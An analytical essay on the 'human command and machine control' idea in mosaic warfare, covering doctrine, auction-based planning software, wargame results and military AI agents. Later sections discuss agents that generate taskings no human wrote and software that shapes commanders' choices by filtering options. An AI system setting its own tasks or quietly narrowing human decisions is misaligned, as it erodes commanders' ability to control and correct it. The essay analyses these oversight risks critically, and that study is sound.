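# Human command and machine control as the division of labor in mosaic warfare

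## Command, control and the background to mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare is an American concept for fighting with many small crewed and uncrewed units that commanders can combine, split up and recombine during an operation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, outlined the idea in 2017, and Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) developed it in detail in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study that DARPA sponsored. They would replace a small fraction of today's large, expensive, multipurpose platforms with a greater number of simple ones. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might take the place of three destroyers. Because the units can be combined in many ways, an enemy has trouble telling which of them to attack and what they are about to do. But Clark and colleagues expected that commanders and their staffs would also struggle to manage so many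 varied elements, and that a headquarters relying on human planners would decide no faster than those planners could work. They also expected jamming to cut junior officers off from headquarters, and junior officers have no planning staff of their own.

Under the proposed remedy, called "human command and machine control", people decide what the force should do, and software works out which units should do it and how. Soldiers normally treat "command and control", or C2, as a single term, so the proposal depends on whether the two functions can be separated.

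### What the two words mean

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes command and control (C2) as the way the Defense Department makes operational decisions. It distinguishes who commands forces, a matter of legal authority, from how they do it, a matter of sensors, computers and radios. This is a fair first approximation, though control involves much more than equipment.

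Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force will do and to order it done. A US commander holds this authority by law, through rank or assignment. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's manual on the subject, lists authority, responsibility, decision making and leadership as the elements of command, and states that "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters." A commander can delegate the authority to make decisions to a subordinate, but remains responsible for what the subordinate does.

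Control is the work of directing, coordinating and adjusting forces so that they carry out the commander's orders. A colonel exercises command by ordering a battalion onto a ridge by dawn. Control then includes working out the road timings, keeping two companies off the same track in the dark, and shifting the artillery's targets when one company runs late. Staff officers do much of this work. The U.S. Army calls control more science than art because it rests on things people can measure and analyze, such as what a vehicle or a weapon can physically do.

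US doctrine treats control as part of command. "Control is inherent in command," according to the Army manual, and *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) quotes the same words from joint doctrine, which covers all the services. The *C2 Terms of Reference* (2023) from the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, adds that a person can have control without command. For example, an officer in a radar aircraft can steer fighters toward an intruder without commanding their squadron.

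People other than the commander already do much of the controlling. The mosaic proposal would give that work to software and also widen what counts as control. The U.S. Army treats both planning the employment of forces and selecting a plan as part of command. In the mosaic proposal, software drafts the plans, and Clark and colleagues classify that as control. They have some precedent, since staff officers have always drafted plans for commanders to approve. But unlike a program, a staff officer holds rank, answers to the commander and can refuse an unlawful order. Human command with machine control therefore reinterprets the doctrine and needs its own argument.

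### A theory in which only people command

In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (*Canadian Military Journal*, 2002), the Canadian defense scientists Pigeau and McCann distinguished command from control differently. They had found the official definitions circular, since NATO's definition of command used the word "control" and its definition of control relied on the definition of command. They started instead from the assumption that only humans command. They defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk. Control therefore includes rules of engagement, standing procedures, weapons, databases and even the chain of command.

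A person firing a rifle exercises both command and control. Deciding when to pull the trigger is command, and watching where the rounds land and correcting the aim is control. If a second person tells the shooter when to start and stop, that person commands and the shooter controls. Rank does not determine who commands. A platoon commander who passes on a superior's order unchanged is only controlling, while a soldier cut off from the group, with nobody to give orders to, can still command.

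Pigeau and McCann's distinction between command and control seems well suited to mosaic warfare, and it does show that the two activities can be assigned to different parties. But it also creates a problem for the proposal. Pigeau and McCann count creating new plans as command, and monitoring, carrying out and adjusting existing procedures as control. Clark and colleagues hope that their software will come up with approaches a human staff would not normally consider. Software that did this would be doing more than control in Pigeau and McCann's sense. Either machines can do part of what the theory reserves for people, or the creative act is the commander's decision to adopt the machine's plan. The theory cannot decide between these readings because it assumes from the start that only humans command.

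Its other argument depends much less on how capable machines are. Pigeau and McCann measure a person's capacity for command by competency, authority and responsibility, and hold that the three should rise together. They call command dangerous when someone has great authority without accepting responsibility, and ineffectual when someone has responsibility without enough authority. Giving an automated system the power to act risks both at once, however well it plans, because the system has authority but cannot accept responsibility, and the human commander must still answer for results she has less control over.

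### Intent, initiative and risk

Commanders have long had to direct people they cannot watch or reach. Their main tool is the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. The U.S. Army wants commanders to prepare it themselves, in a brief paragraph clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Staffs base their plans on it, and subordinates fall back on it when a plan fails and they have lost radio contact.

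This way of leading is called mission command: the commander sets the purpose and limits, and subordinates choose the method. The Army traces it to the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik*, which the German army wrote into its regulations in 1888. The manual's best illustration is an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he wanted Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the resources of the enemy's interior damaged. He gave Sherman no plan of campaign, left him "free to execute it in your own way", and asked only to see what he proposed. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, set out a plan and showed that he understood how it fit into the wider strategy.

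Mission command delegates decisions because no one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with them all. The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative is the most demanding principle for subordinates. They follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation, and then they have a duty to depart from it within the commander's intent.

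Risk acceptance means that commanders estimate the danger to the force and the mission, reduce it where they can, and knowingly take on the rest because the objective is worth it. The manual distinguishes this from gambling, in which a commander risks the force "without a reasonable level of information about the outcome". It also warns against waiting for perfect intelligence, since the opportunity may pass. When software supplies the estimates, a commander who cannot judge them cannot be sure whether she is accepting a risk or gambling.

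### Kill chains, plans and loops

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US Air Force's version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. McGiffin divides the work among sensors that collect information, communicators that relay it, processors that analyze it, a decider that picks a course of action, and effectors that carry it out. A tank performs all these functions in one vehicle. Its optics collect information, its crew relay it by talking to one another, the targeting computer and gunner process it, the vehicle commander decides to engage, and the gun fires. Mosaic warfare spreads these functions over many units, so that several sensors might serve several weapons, an arrangement usually called a kill web. A person or a program must then choose which combination of units to use.

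A force package is the set of units picked for one task. A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan that sets out which forces do what, how and when. A headquarters usually prepares more than one COA, and the commander chooses among them.

With a human *in* the loop, an automated system cannot act until a person approves that particular action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. If the person does nothing, an attack goes ahead only when the human is on the loop.

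Neither phrase indicates how long the person has to decide or how much she knows. The US policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, instead sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The loop phrases also describe the release of a weapon better than they describe planning, where a person may approve every plan without helping to write any of them.

### The case for machine control, and the case against

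The simplest argument for machine control is the number of possible assignments. Twenty units that could each go to any of five tasks can be assigned in about 95 trillion ways, even before tactics and routes are considered. Most of these would be impractical, but a staff with an hour to plan will consider only a handful, probably the familiar ones. Software can search far more widely, though it too must skip most of the possibilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, defense officials also argue that future conflicts may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the current process of analysis and orders takes days.

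Clark and colleagues also argue that mission command, as the services now practice it, leaves a cut-off junior officer to improvise without planners. They think such an officer will either decide badly or fall back on habits that an enemy can predict, and that planning software would do the missing staff's work. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, likewise hold that algorithms augment mission command rather than replace it. They imagine a soldier giving an autonomous swarm an objective, a purpose and some limits, much as a commander would to a subordinate. They say this requires the algorithm and the soldier to share a set of reference points, and they want the Army to build an inventory of these as data. Grant could be brief with Sherman because they already shared such reference points from fighting long campaigns together.

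The first objections concern the nature of war. The U.S. Army denies that war can be "precisely controlled by machines, calculations, or processes", because thinking enemies adapt and chance interferes. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot reliably complement, let alone replace, human understanding of the strategic environment, and that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important. (The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's model of decision as observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) This argument is strong against letting software decide what a force should try to achieve, which the mosaic proposal leaves to people, but much weaker against letting software match drones to radar sites.

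A more awkward objection is that the technology may move decisions up the chain of command. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that networks already let political leaders direct tactical events in real time, and that faster systems could overcentralize control. Pigeau and McCann cite a precedent from Vietnam, described by the historian Martin van Creveld, in which a company commander in a firefight had the battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander above him, and the division commander higher still. McGiffin concludes that mission command will have to change, because AI shortens the delay between seeing and acting without requiring a commander to delegate more authority.

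One side expects planning software to strengthen junior leaders, and the other expects it to remove a reason for having them decide. Much of this disagreement is about whether communications links will hold. Clark and colleagues assume that an enemy will break the links between headquarters and the front. McGiffin is writing about Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to join every service's sensors and weapons in one network, and the Congressional Research Service records doubts that such a network could survive heavy electronic attack. Where the links do hold, the software itself will not stop a distant general from making junior leaders' decisions for them.

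### Six steps in a decision

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are too coarse for comparing a wargame with an air-defense battery or a targeting office. Dividing a decision into six steps and asking who carried out each one makes the comparison easier. An ordinary strike planned entirely by people illustrates the steps. In this example, a division must cross a river tomorrow night, and an enemy rocket battery is in range of the crossing site.

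1. Set the task. The division commander wants the battery out of action by ten in the evening and kept that way until morning. She will risk drones to do it but no aircrews, and she rules out any strike close to a village clinic nearby.
2. Release the forces. She makes one artillery battalion and three reconnaissance drones available. She holds back a second artillery battalion to cover the crossing itself.
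3. Generate options. Her staff sketch perhaps six ways of doing the job and drop three of them as too slow or too close to the clinic. The three COAs that reach her desk are the option set.
4. Estimate results and risk. For each COA the staff judge the chance of success, the ammunition it will use and the danger to civilians and to their own troops. The intelligence officer points out that the last sighting of the launchers is five hours old.
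5. Choose. The commander picks the COA that sends a drone to confirm the position before the guns fire. In doing so she accepts the risk that remains. She could also have rejected all three and sent the staff back to work.
6. Adjust or stop. The drone finds that the launchers have moved 400 meters, toward the clinic. An artillery officer with authority to halt the mission does so, and fires only after they have moved clear. Afterwards the drone goes back to check the damage, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

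In real headquarters, people return to earlier steps and skip ahead. If the estimate at the fourth step is alarming, everyone will often go back to the third, and in an emergency one person may run through all six steps in a few seconds.

In this strike the commander set the task, chose the plan and released the forces. The staff generated the options and estimated their results, and a subordinate with delegated authority made the first adjustment. The commander's choice was real, but the staff had already shaped it by dropping three plans and estimating the results of the others. She could question them about both because they worked down the corridor, and she knew which of them tended to be optimistic. A human in the loop keeps the fifth step, while a human on the loop may have only the sixth.

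## What the commander does and what the machine does in the 2020 proposal

Under the mosaic proposal, the commander sets the tasks, releases the forces and chooses the plan. Software generates the options and estimates their results, and the units make much of the adjustment once an operation is under way. Clark and colleagues described this process in 2020 for a system that nobody had yet built, and called its benefits "largely theoretical". Their description is detailed enough to show several places where the software's work extends into the commander's role.

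### From task order to plan

In an invented case, a captain holds a small island with a dozen drones and uncrewed boats, and her superior wants friendly ships to get through a nearby strait tonight. The enemy has a radar on the far shore and, somewhere behind it, a truck that launches anti-ship missiles. The captain decides to jam the radar and find the truck. Clark and colleagues leave this decision entirely to people. They expect a commander to work out her overall approach, guided by her superior's intent, before she gives the software any tasks.

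She then types in her task orders. In the simplified system that Clark and colleagues used for their wargames, the orders specified each task's nature, context, priority, timing, location and tolerated risk. She also picks an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software's predictions start from this estimate, so if she assumes one missile truck and there are three, every plan she sees will look safer than it is.

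Next the software lists the units it can communicate with, leaving some out if there are too many for one person to manage. The captain decides which of the listed units to release, and might keep two drones back to watch her own beach.

The software sends a query to each released unit. The unit replies with its position, relevant capabilities and physical condition, and this reply serves as a bid for the task. A fast, well-maintained drone that is already nearby and carries the right sensor makes a good bid. Clark and colleagues compare the process to ride-hailing apps such as Uber, which give the job to the driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. Unlike a ride, however, a military task may need several units. Jamming a radar may take one drone to locate the signal, another to jam it and a third to relay messages. The software therefore has to assemble bids into complete kill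 chains and model how each would perform. It then gives the captain one or more COAs, which set out the force package, tactics and movements for every task.

The model has to be quick, because a detailed simulation that runs for minutes can't inform a decision due in seconds. Clark and colleagues therefore suggest machine learning, in which a program uses data from earlier operations to predict how a new one will turn out. Deep neural networks, the method behind most recent AI, need a lot of data that closely resembles the data they will process in use. Little such data exists for jamming an enemy's air-defense radars, and some of it may come from simulated radars. For cases like this, Clark and colleagues would use statistical methods that need less data.

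They also concede that it is hard to trace a machine-learning prediction back to the data behind it. They propose that the software explain its results, for example with a picture of the plan's maneuvers, kill chains and communications. The picture would help the captain understand the plan, but it would do little to explain why the model gives the plan a 70 percent chance of success rather than 40.

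The estimates matter most when a plan is unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues accept that some unorthodox COAs may have a lower probability of success than traditional tactics, but think they could work better in practice because the enemy would not expect them. If so, the model's estimate leaves out surprise, and the captain has to account for it herself. She can reasonably choose a plan with a worse score on those grounds, but she needs to know which factors the estimate includes.

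She and any staff she has then check the COAs against her strategy and her superior's guidance. Clark and colleagues treat the time this takes as a natural limit on how many tasks one commander can handle. If none of the COAs suits her, she changes the task orders and reruns the system. Commanders in the wargames had no other remedy. The rules barred them from assembling their own plans because Clark and colleagues wanted to stop them from falling back on predictable habits. Under that rule, a captain who is sure one boat is in the wrong place can only change her inputs until the software moves it. Elsewhere in the study, Clark and colleagues describe commanders revising plans before issuing orders, so the ban may apply more to the game than to the proposal.

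Each rerun takes away some of the speed the system is supposed to provide. While the captain deliberates, units may drift out of position, lose contact or come under fire. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the delay to be much shorter than in traditional planning.

Once the commander has chosen, her staff send the orders to the units. Clark and colleagues expect the software to take over this job later. A staff officer who writes out a boat's route may notice that it crosses a friendly minefield, and automating the orders would remove that check.

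The units report back when they finish, when they find they cannot do the task, or when they see something the captain told them to watch for, such as an unexpected enemy force. She can then change the tasks or stop the operation. Her control at this stage depends on how well she predicted which events she would want to hear about, and on whether the report gets through.

### What the auction decides

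In the wargame system, the software filled the tasks in priority order. This can produce a plan that the commander would never have picked, even though it seems to respect her wishes.

Suppose the captain has ranked the radar first, as task A, and the truck second, as task B. Drone X carries a good jammer and a good camera. Drone Y has a jammer that is nearly as good and a poor camera. Their bids, in this invented example, are their chances of success:

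| | Task A: jam the radar | Task B: find the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Drone X | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Drone Y | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The software starts with the radar and gives it to X, the higher bidder. That leaves Y to look for the truck. If the two tasks succeed or fail independently, the chance that both succeed is 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24. With the drones swapped, it is 0.78 × 0.75, or 0.585. Assigning the tasks in priority order therefore raises the chance of success on the radar by two percentage points and lowers it on the truck by 45.

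The assumption that the two tasks are independent is doubtful, since bad weather could spoil both. But the swap is better however the tasks are connected, because the chance that both succeed is between 0.10 and 0.30 for the original assignment and between 0.53 and 0.75 for the swap.

Assuming the values of the two tasks simply add up, the original assignment makes sense only if jamming the radar is worth more than 22.5 times as much as finding the truck (0.45 divided by 0.02). The captain might believe that, but she entered only a ranking. By putting the radar first, she may have meant that her force should jam it if it could not do both jobs, in which case she would want the swap. Or she may have meant that no gain on the truck could justify any loss on the radar. Whoever wrote the assignment rule chose the second meaning for her, perhaps years earlier.

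Her entry for tolerated risk might change where X is sent. Suppose she has asked for at least a 75 percent chance of jamming the radar. Both drones qualify, so software that treats 75 percent as good enough can send X after the truck. But if the software only rejects bids below 75 percent and then takes the highest, X still goes to the radar.

The captain could also get the better plan by rerunning the system with the truck ranked first, although she does not believe that ranking. X would then get the truck and Y the radar.

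A simpler remedy is to show the commander both assignments. The wargame system offered three COAs at a time, each covering all the tasks, so she could make the trade-off herself if one of them included the swap. That depends on how the software picks the COAs, since all three could send X to the radar.

Even with more computing power, someone would have to decide how much of one task to give up for another. Two drones can be matched one-to-one with two tasks in only two ways, and mathematicians have long had fast methods for matching many workers to many jobs, but those methods require someone to specify what counts as the best match. Force packages are harder because the value of one unit depends on which others go with it. Clark and colleagues write that their software could "exhaustively assess" combinations of units and tactics, but an auction that fills one task at a time avoids doing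 so. With either approach, the trade-off between tasks is a command decision, even though the proposal makes the auction part of machine control.

### Command that follows communications

The auction can use only the units the captain can communicate with. Today the US military generally decides who commands whom and then tries to build a communications network to match. Clark and colleagues expect jamming to break such a network, so they would base command relationships on whatever communications survive. They call this context-centric command, control, and communications (C3).

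The proposal starts with a network that passes messages from neighbor to neighbor, so each unit needs to reach only one other. Jamming, terrain or incompatible radios may still break the network into pieces. The control system then divides the force into cells, each made up of a commander and the units she can reliably contact. It leaves out units that are too hard to reach or that she does not need for her tasks, which also keeps her force small enough for her to manage. Every cell runs a copy of the planning software, so a junior leader with hardly any staff can still get a plan.

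Suppose the captain's boats pass behind a headland and lose contact with her, but a lieutenant on a patrol vessel can still reach them. The system moves the boats into the lieutenant's cell, and he can now give them tasks. If the boats were helping the captain's drones jam the radar, the lieutenant, who may be unable to talk to the captain, might call them back to protect his own vessel, leaving her drones without support.

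Clark and colleagues therefore want linked tasks to stay under a single commander. In this case, either the lieutenant takes over the whole jamming job or the captain does it with what she has left. The software has to identify which tasks are linked, and the links are not always obvious. Jamming the radar and finding the truck involve different places and equipment, but they belong together because both protect the ships in the strait. The software can account for that link only if someone has entered it.

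A unit that loses contact with everyone continues its last task. It uses its own sensors and a model of what the other units are probably doing to stay out of their way and fit in with their actions. When contact returns, the units exchange data and correct their pictures of the situation. Clark and colleagues propose this for temporary outages, and it seems much less promising for long ones. After three hours, for example, a boat may still be following a plan that depends on a partner that sank in the first ten minutes.

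Moving the boats from the captain to the lieutenant also raises a legal question. SCSP (2024), an American think tank on technology and national security, explains that a unit can have several control relationships but never more than one command relationship, which gives it a single chain of responsibility. An automatic transfer must not leave the boats with two commanders or with none, and both officers have to know about it. That is hard to guarantee when the transfer happens because they cannot communicate. A senior commander could deal with this by ordering in advance who takes over which units, and when. The software would then be carrying out a human order rather than deciding who commands.

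### Who has the initiative

Clark and colleagues present this arrangement as a form of mission command, in which units "act with autonomy according to mission-command style task orders". That description fits the lieutenant. He knows what his superiors want, can set new tasks when the situation changes, and has software to turn those tasks into plans. He has at least as much initiative as he would under ordinary mission command, and more help with planning.

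The uncrewed boats cannot show the disciplined initiative that mission command requires of subordinates. If the friendly ships turned back, a sergeant aboard a crewed boat would see little reason to keep jamming the radar and giving away the boat's position. An uncrewed boat ordered to jam until four in the morning would continue unless the captain had listed the ships' turning back as a condition for stopping.

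The boat can choose how to do its task but cannot reconsider the task itself. Its orders may not include the purpose, since "context" is the only entry in the wargame's task orders where a purpose would obviously fit. The captain applies her intent when she writes the orders and again when she reviews the COAs. After that, only a person in contact with the boat can apply it. This may well be what most commanders want, since an armed boat that reinterpreted its orders would frighten its own side. But it leaves the initiative in a mosaic force to the people in each cell, and a cell has very little initiative if its commander dies or loses contact.

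In an earlier article on what they called "Decision Maneuver", Clark, Patt and Schramm (2019) held that command "must remain centralized with human leaders" while control became more decentralized, perhaps as part of the operating system of each drone or vehicle. They already expected people in a mosaic force to use mission command. By 2020 they proposed spreading command itself among very junior leaders, though they had doubts about mission command as the services practiced it.

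Clark and Patt were more enthusiastic in *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, an undated commentary written before the Pentagon made public its strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). They argued that mission command should be the military's primary way of making decisions, not merely a fallback for units that lose contact. A headquarters that expects to lose contact has to choose several steps ahead, while field commanders can leave the details until they know more. They also saw the variety of junior leaders' choices as an advantage, because the enemy has to prepare for more of them.

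In 2020 the worry had been that isolated junior leaders would be predictable. The two positions are compatible if planning software gives those leaders options they would not have thought of. But the software could also make them act more alike. If every lieutenant has the same software and accepts its first suggestion, an enemy who obtains a copy can predict fairly well what all of them will do.

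In the JADC2 commentary, Clark and Patt moved away from the 2020 study's exhaustive search because they thought it probably infeasible to develop every plan from scratch. They suggested that the software adapt "playbooks" of plans from earlier real or simulated operations. But in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a chapter for a December 2021 symposium in Japan, Clark wanted tools that could go beyond past engagements and doctrine to surprise an opponent. A playbook saves time by starting from what has worked before, but this makes surprise harder. Simulated operations might reconcile the two aims if the simulations contain tactics nobody has tried and predict their results well enough to trust.

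Clark kept the original division of labor in that chapter, but added that commanders should see each COA's likelihood of success and how it might affect the opponent's choices. This reflected a growing emphasis on optionality, the range of actions still open to a force. Earlier that year, Clark and Patt (2021) had urged the US military to "prioritize optionality over predictability and adaptability over connectivity". Optionality would make the captain's auction harder to judge. Holding drone X in reserve might be worth more than using it on either task, but someone would have to decide how much to reduce the chance of success tonight in order to keep more options for the next day.

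### The boundary around the machine's part

Clark and colleagues define the limit of the software's role by distinguishing narrow AI from general AI. They use "narrow AI" to mean a system that supports a particular function, in this case predicting the results of operations set out in the commander's task orders. Their example of general AI is a control system that determines what tasks to do, generates its own task orders and approves the course of action.

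This is an unusual use of the terms. People normally call an AI system general because of the range of things it can do, while this boundary depends on what the system has authority to decide. A crude program of a few lines could cross it by setting its own tasks, for example if it ordered an attack on any radar that switched on and then approved the highest-scoring plan. A far more capable system could stay within the boundary as long as people set the tasks and approved the plans, so the boundary does not go out of date when the software improves.

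AI agents make the division between human command and machine control harder to maintain than the planning software of 2020 did. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes agents as autonomous, goal-oriented software that can perceive, decide and act on its own initiative. Whether they stay on the control side of that division depends on what their users let them do.

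The Pentagon's Agent Network is a current example. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It also says the system does not select or strike targets autonomously. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

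As the department describes it, Agent Network stays inside the 2020 boundary because people still approve what happens, but it comes closer to setting the tasks. The captain's software does nothing until she enters a task order, whereas an agent that scans continuously can bring her a target she has not asked about, along with options for dealing with it. Even if she rejects them all, the agent has influenced what she thinks about that morning. The department's assurance covers selecting and striking targets, while the boundary Clark and colleagues drew also covers deciding what needs doing.

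Clark and colleagues' plans for the software also move toward the boundary between human command and machine control. They expected commanders to examine its recommendations closely at first and accept them more readily as it built up a good record. Later, the software would manage the execution of tasks. *Losing the Loop*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, includes a scale of autonomy. One level covers systems that select and execute actions independently "within defined mission sets", and the next level up covers self-directed action across complex environments. The mature mosaic system would probably belong at the lower level, since people would still define the missions. For that level, INSS lists a risk that people will defer to a system because it seems reliable. Clark and colleagues had hoped for much the same change in behavior and called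 it trust. Whether it is good depends on whether the software's record comes from situations like the one the commander is in.

INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* rejects the commercial model of agents as "primary drivers" for military command and control. It argues that human commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace of decisions. Software built for speed and an enemy's equally fast software may respond to each other in a cycle that escalates before anyone understands it. This concern is a problem for the 2020 proposal, which counts faster decisions among its main benefits. The commander's review is the main safeguard against acting too fast in the 2020 process, but it is also the step that commanders are under pressure to speed up.

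Some officers would go further than the 2020 proposal. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the US military should treat AI agents as subordinates under mission command and give them a commander's intent to act on. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, draws partly on agents he runs at home as a hobby, which is weak evidence of how agents would behave in a war. He describes agents that create subordinate agents and "issue taskings no human wrote". This partly departs from the division between human command and machine control that Clark and colleagues proposed, because the software would generate its own task orders, even if a person had set the overall mission.

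Nichols accepts that agents cannot be held accountable for what they do and would leave all responsibility with the human commander. He wants units to count the agents they run and the taskings that no human wrote, and he would not yet let such units use physical force.

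## Commanders choosing among machine-made plans in the mosaic wargames

The 2020 study included three wargames in which people planned operations with a stand-in for the control software. Nobody had built a mosaic force, so Clark and colleagues assumed that engineers had solved its problems with logistics, communications, autonomy and machine control. The games therefore resemble the proposal more closely than any real force does, but almost everything except the players was hypothetical.

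All three scenarios were set in about 2035. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies, and in the third, they tried to break up a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. Two teams played each scenario with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The traditional team had the force the Pentagon currently plans to own, and its planners worked out force packages and tactics themselves. The mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells, each with a third of the mosaic units and a computer running the simplified control system. The mosaic team had more people than the traditional team, which may have helped it handle more tasks.

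In each turn, a planning cell entered its task orders and either picked one of the software's three courses of action or changed its inputs and tried again. The organizers then calculated the outcome against a scripted enemy and could adjust the script in response to the players' moves. A turn represented two to six hours of fighting.

Players and software therefore divided the six decision steps much as in the proposal, except that players made their adjustments between turns, after seeing the results. The games offer little evidence about whether a commander would notice a bad plan in time to stop it.

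### Quick acceptance

Clark and colleagues wanted to find out whether commanders could come to trust a machine's plans. They report that players quickly accepted the system and most of the courses of action it proposed. Players regarded these as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time refining them, which helped the players plan faster than the traditional team. They were also willing to consider plans with unfamiliar combinations of units, though they did not always approve them.

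This is evidence that people will use such a system. It is weaker evidence that they exercised judgment over it, because Clark and colleagues say players tended to accept the force packages and tactics "without significant question or analysis". They attribute this to the simplicity of the game. The software had no realistic simulation behind it and described the units very crudely, so players had little to analyze.

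According to the same chapter, players often questioned the usefulness of COAs with novel force packages or unconventional tactics. Both statements can be true if players accepted conventional-looking plans and questioned only the unfamiliar ones. That would be natural, but it would fit poorly with mosaic warfare, which relies on unfamiliar plans to surprise the enemy. Players would also give too little scrutiny to a conventional-looking plan with a serious flaw.

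When players did ask how a force package would operate, the software often couldn't show them which communications links the plan relied on, how the units would move and work together, or how much each unit contributed to the result. Clark and colleagues hoped that showing each unit's contribution would make commanders less inclined to break up a package and use its units elsewhere. It might also have the opposite effect if a commander saw that one of the boats was contributing almost nothing.

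To help players compare COAs quickly, the system gave each one a figure of merit, a single number that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the package met the criteria in the task orders. Clark and colleagues say it was not a true measure of the force's capability, but the teams focused on it when they chose among the three COAs. This was understandable, since the plans were complicated, the explanations were limited, and the number seemed to show which plan was best.

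The games could have shown whether the players' choices made any difference. The organizers calculated results with a deterministic model, in which the same moves always produced the same outcome, partly so that they could rerun turns later and examine the alternatives. They could have run all three COAs from a turn to check whether the players had picked the best one, or whether the figure of merit had ranked it first. The published results instead compare the mosaic team with the traditional team. They do not report how many COAs the players rejected, or any test of whether players would notice a deliberately bad plan.

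### When software fills the list

Even a careful player could choose only from the plans the software offered. A commander may have full authority to choose, but if a machine decides which plans reach her, it may have already made the important choices before she sees the list.

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes two problems in machine-assisted targeting. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander with this bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. The second is the "triage trap", in which the other targets never appear on the screen. Teaching the commander to be more skeptical would help with automation bias but not with the triage trap, because she can't question the omission of a target she doesn't know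 about.

A commander choosing from a short list may never see the plan she would like best. Suppose the software can produce 200 workable plans and shows her the three with the highest figures of merit. If the figure of merit has nothing to do with what she values, the plan she would like best is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so it makes her list only 1.5 percent of the time (3 in 200).

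The commander's judgment still helps. If she always picks the best of the three plans, she will get about the 50th-best of the 200 on average, while always taking the first plan on the list would get her about the 100th. If the software showed her ten plans, her average choice would improve to about the 18th.

A real figure of merit should do better than this. Suppose it reliably places the better 100 plans above the worse 100 but is useless for ranking the plans within each half. The commander will never see a plan from the bottom half, which is a benefit. But her favorite still reaches the list only 3 percent of the time, and her average choice is about the 25th-best plan. She loses little if the top 30 are nearly interchangeable, but she may lose a great deal if only one of them keeps the fighting away from a village clinic and the score doesn't account for the clinic.

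The wargame software built its COAs by auction and may never have ranked a long list of plans, so these numbers illustrate the general problem and are not estimates for the games. But the software's figure of merit combined two different measures in one number, which makes the problem likely. Changing only the weights of the two measures can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one invented plan scores 0.90 for effectiveness and 0.60 for meeting the commander's criteria, and a second scores 0.70 and 0.85. The second plan wins by 0.775 to 0.75 if the measures count equally, but the first wins by 0.78 to 0.76 if effectiveness counts for 60 percent of the total.

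Brookings (2020) distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which specifies how much each outcome is worth. It argues that human judgment has become more valuable because machine learning has made prediction easier. In the wargames, estimating a plan's effectiveness was prediction, while deciding that effectiveness should count for 60 percent of the score was judgment. As with the auction's priority rule, a programmer may have made that judgment on the commander's behalf.

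### What commanders can still control

One reply is that human staffs filter options too, as the staff planning the river-crossing strike did when they dropped three of their six plans, and people don't normally conclude from this that the commander isn't in command. Software that evaluates all 200 possible plans and shows the commander three has also considered more options than a staff that sketches six and never thinks of the other 194.

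I think this reply refutes the claim that machine-made lists are uniquely limiting, but it doesn't show that they are as good as lists made by a staff. A staff that has worked with a commander for a year knows many things she has never written down, such as how she feels about risking a medical unit. She can also ask them which plans they rejected and why. A planning system could keep its rejected plans and let her search them, but the version in the wargames offered only three COAs and the option to rerun the planner.

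Players had more power than the short list suggests, because they could change the inputs and rerun the software. Besides rewriting their task orders, they could adjust the relative priorities of the tasks, the estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness, the preference for crewed or uncrewed units, and the amount of reconnaissance in each package. They got a sense of how the software worked by seeing how these changes affected the COAs, and Clark and colleagues thought this strengthened their trust in it. Rerunning is also a decent way to look for missing plans. For example, a commander who wonders whether she could do the job with fewer crewed ships can change that preference and see what the software produces.

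This works only if the commander suspects that something is missing and has an input that corresponds to it. A high figure of merit gives her little reason to look for omissions. Since the rules barred players from building their own plans, a commander whose good idea didn't fit any of the inputs had no way to use it.

A better defense of the proposal is that choosing among courses of action (COAs) may not be the commander's most important decision. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that AI could, "in a perfect world", take over technical and tactical details and leave people more time for strategic choices. Something like this happened in the third wargame. The mosaic team first spread its forces across many risky tasks and accepted heavy losses, mostly of small or uncrewed units. It then concentrated on the main missile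 sites to improve its chance of success there, and afterwards spread out again to keep the enemy from recovering. Players made those decisions and carried them out through their task orders, so they could have accepted the highest-scoring COA every time and still directed the campaign.

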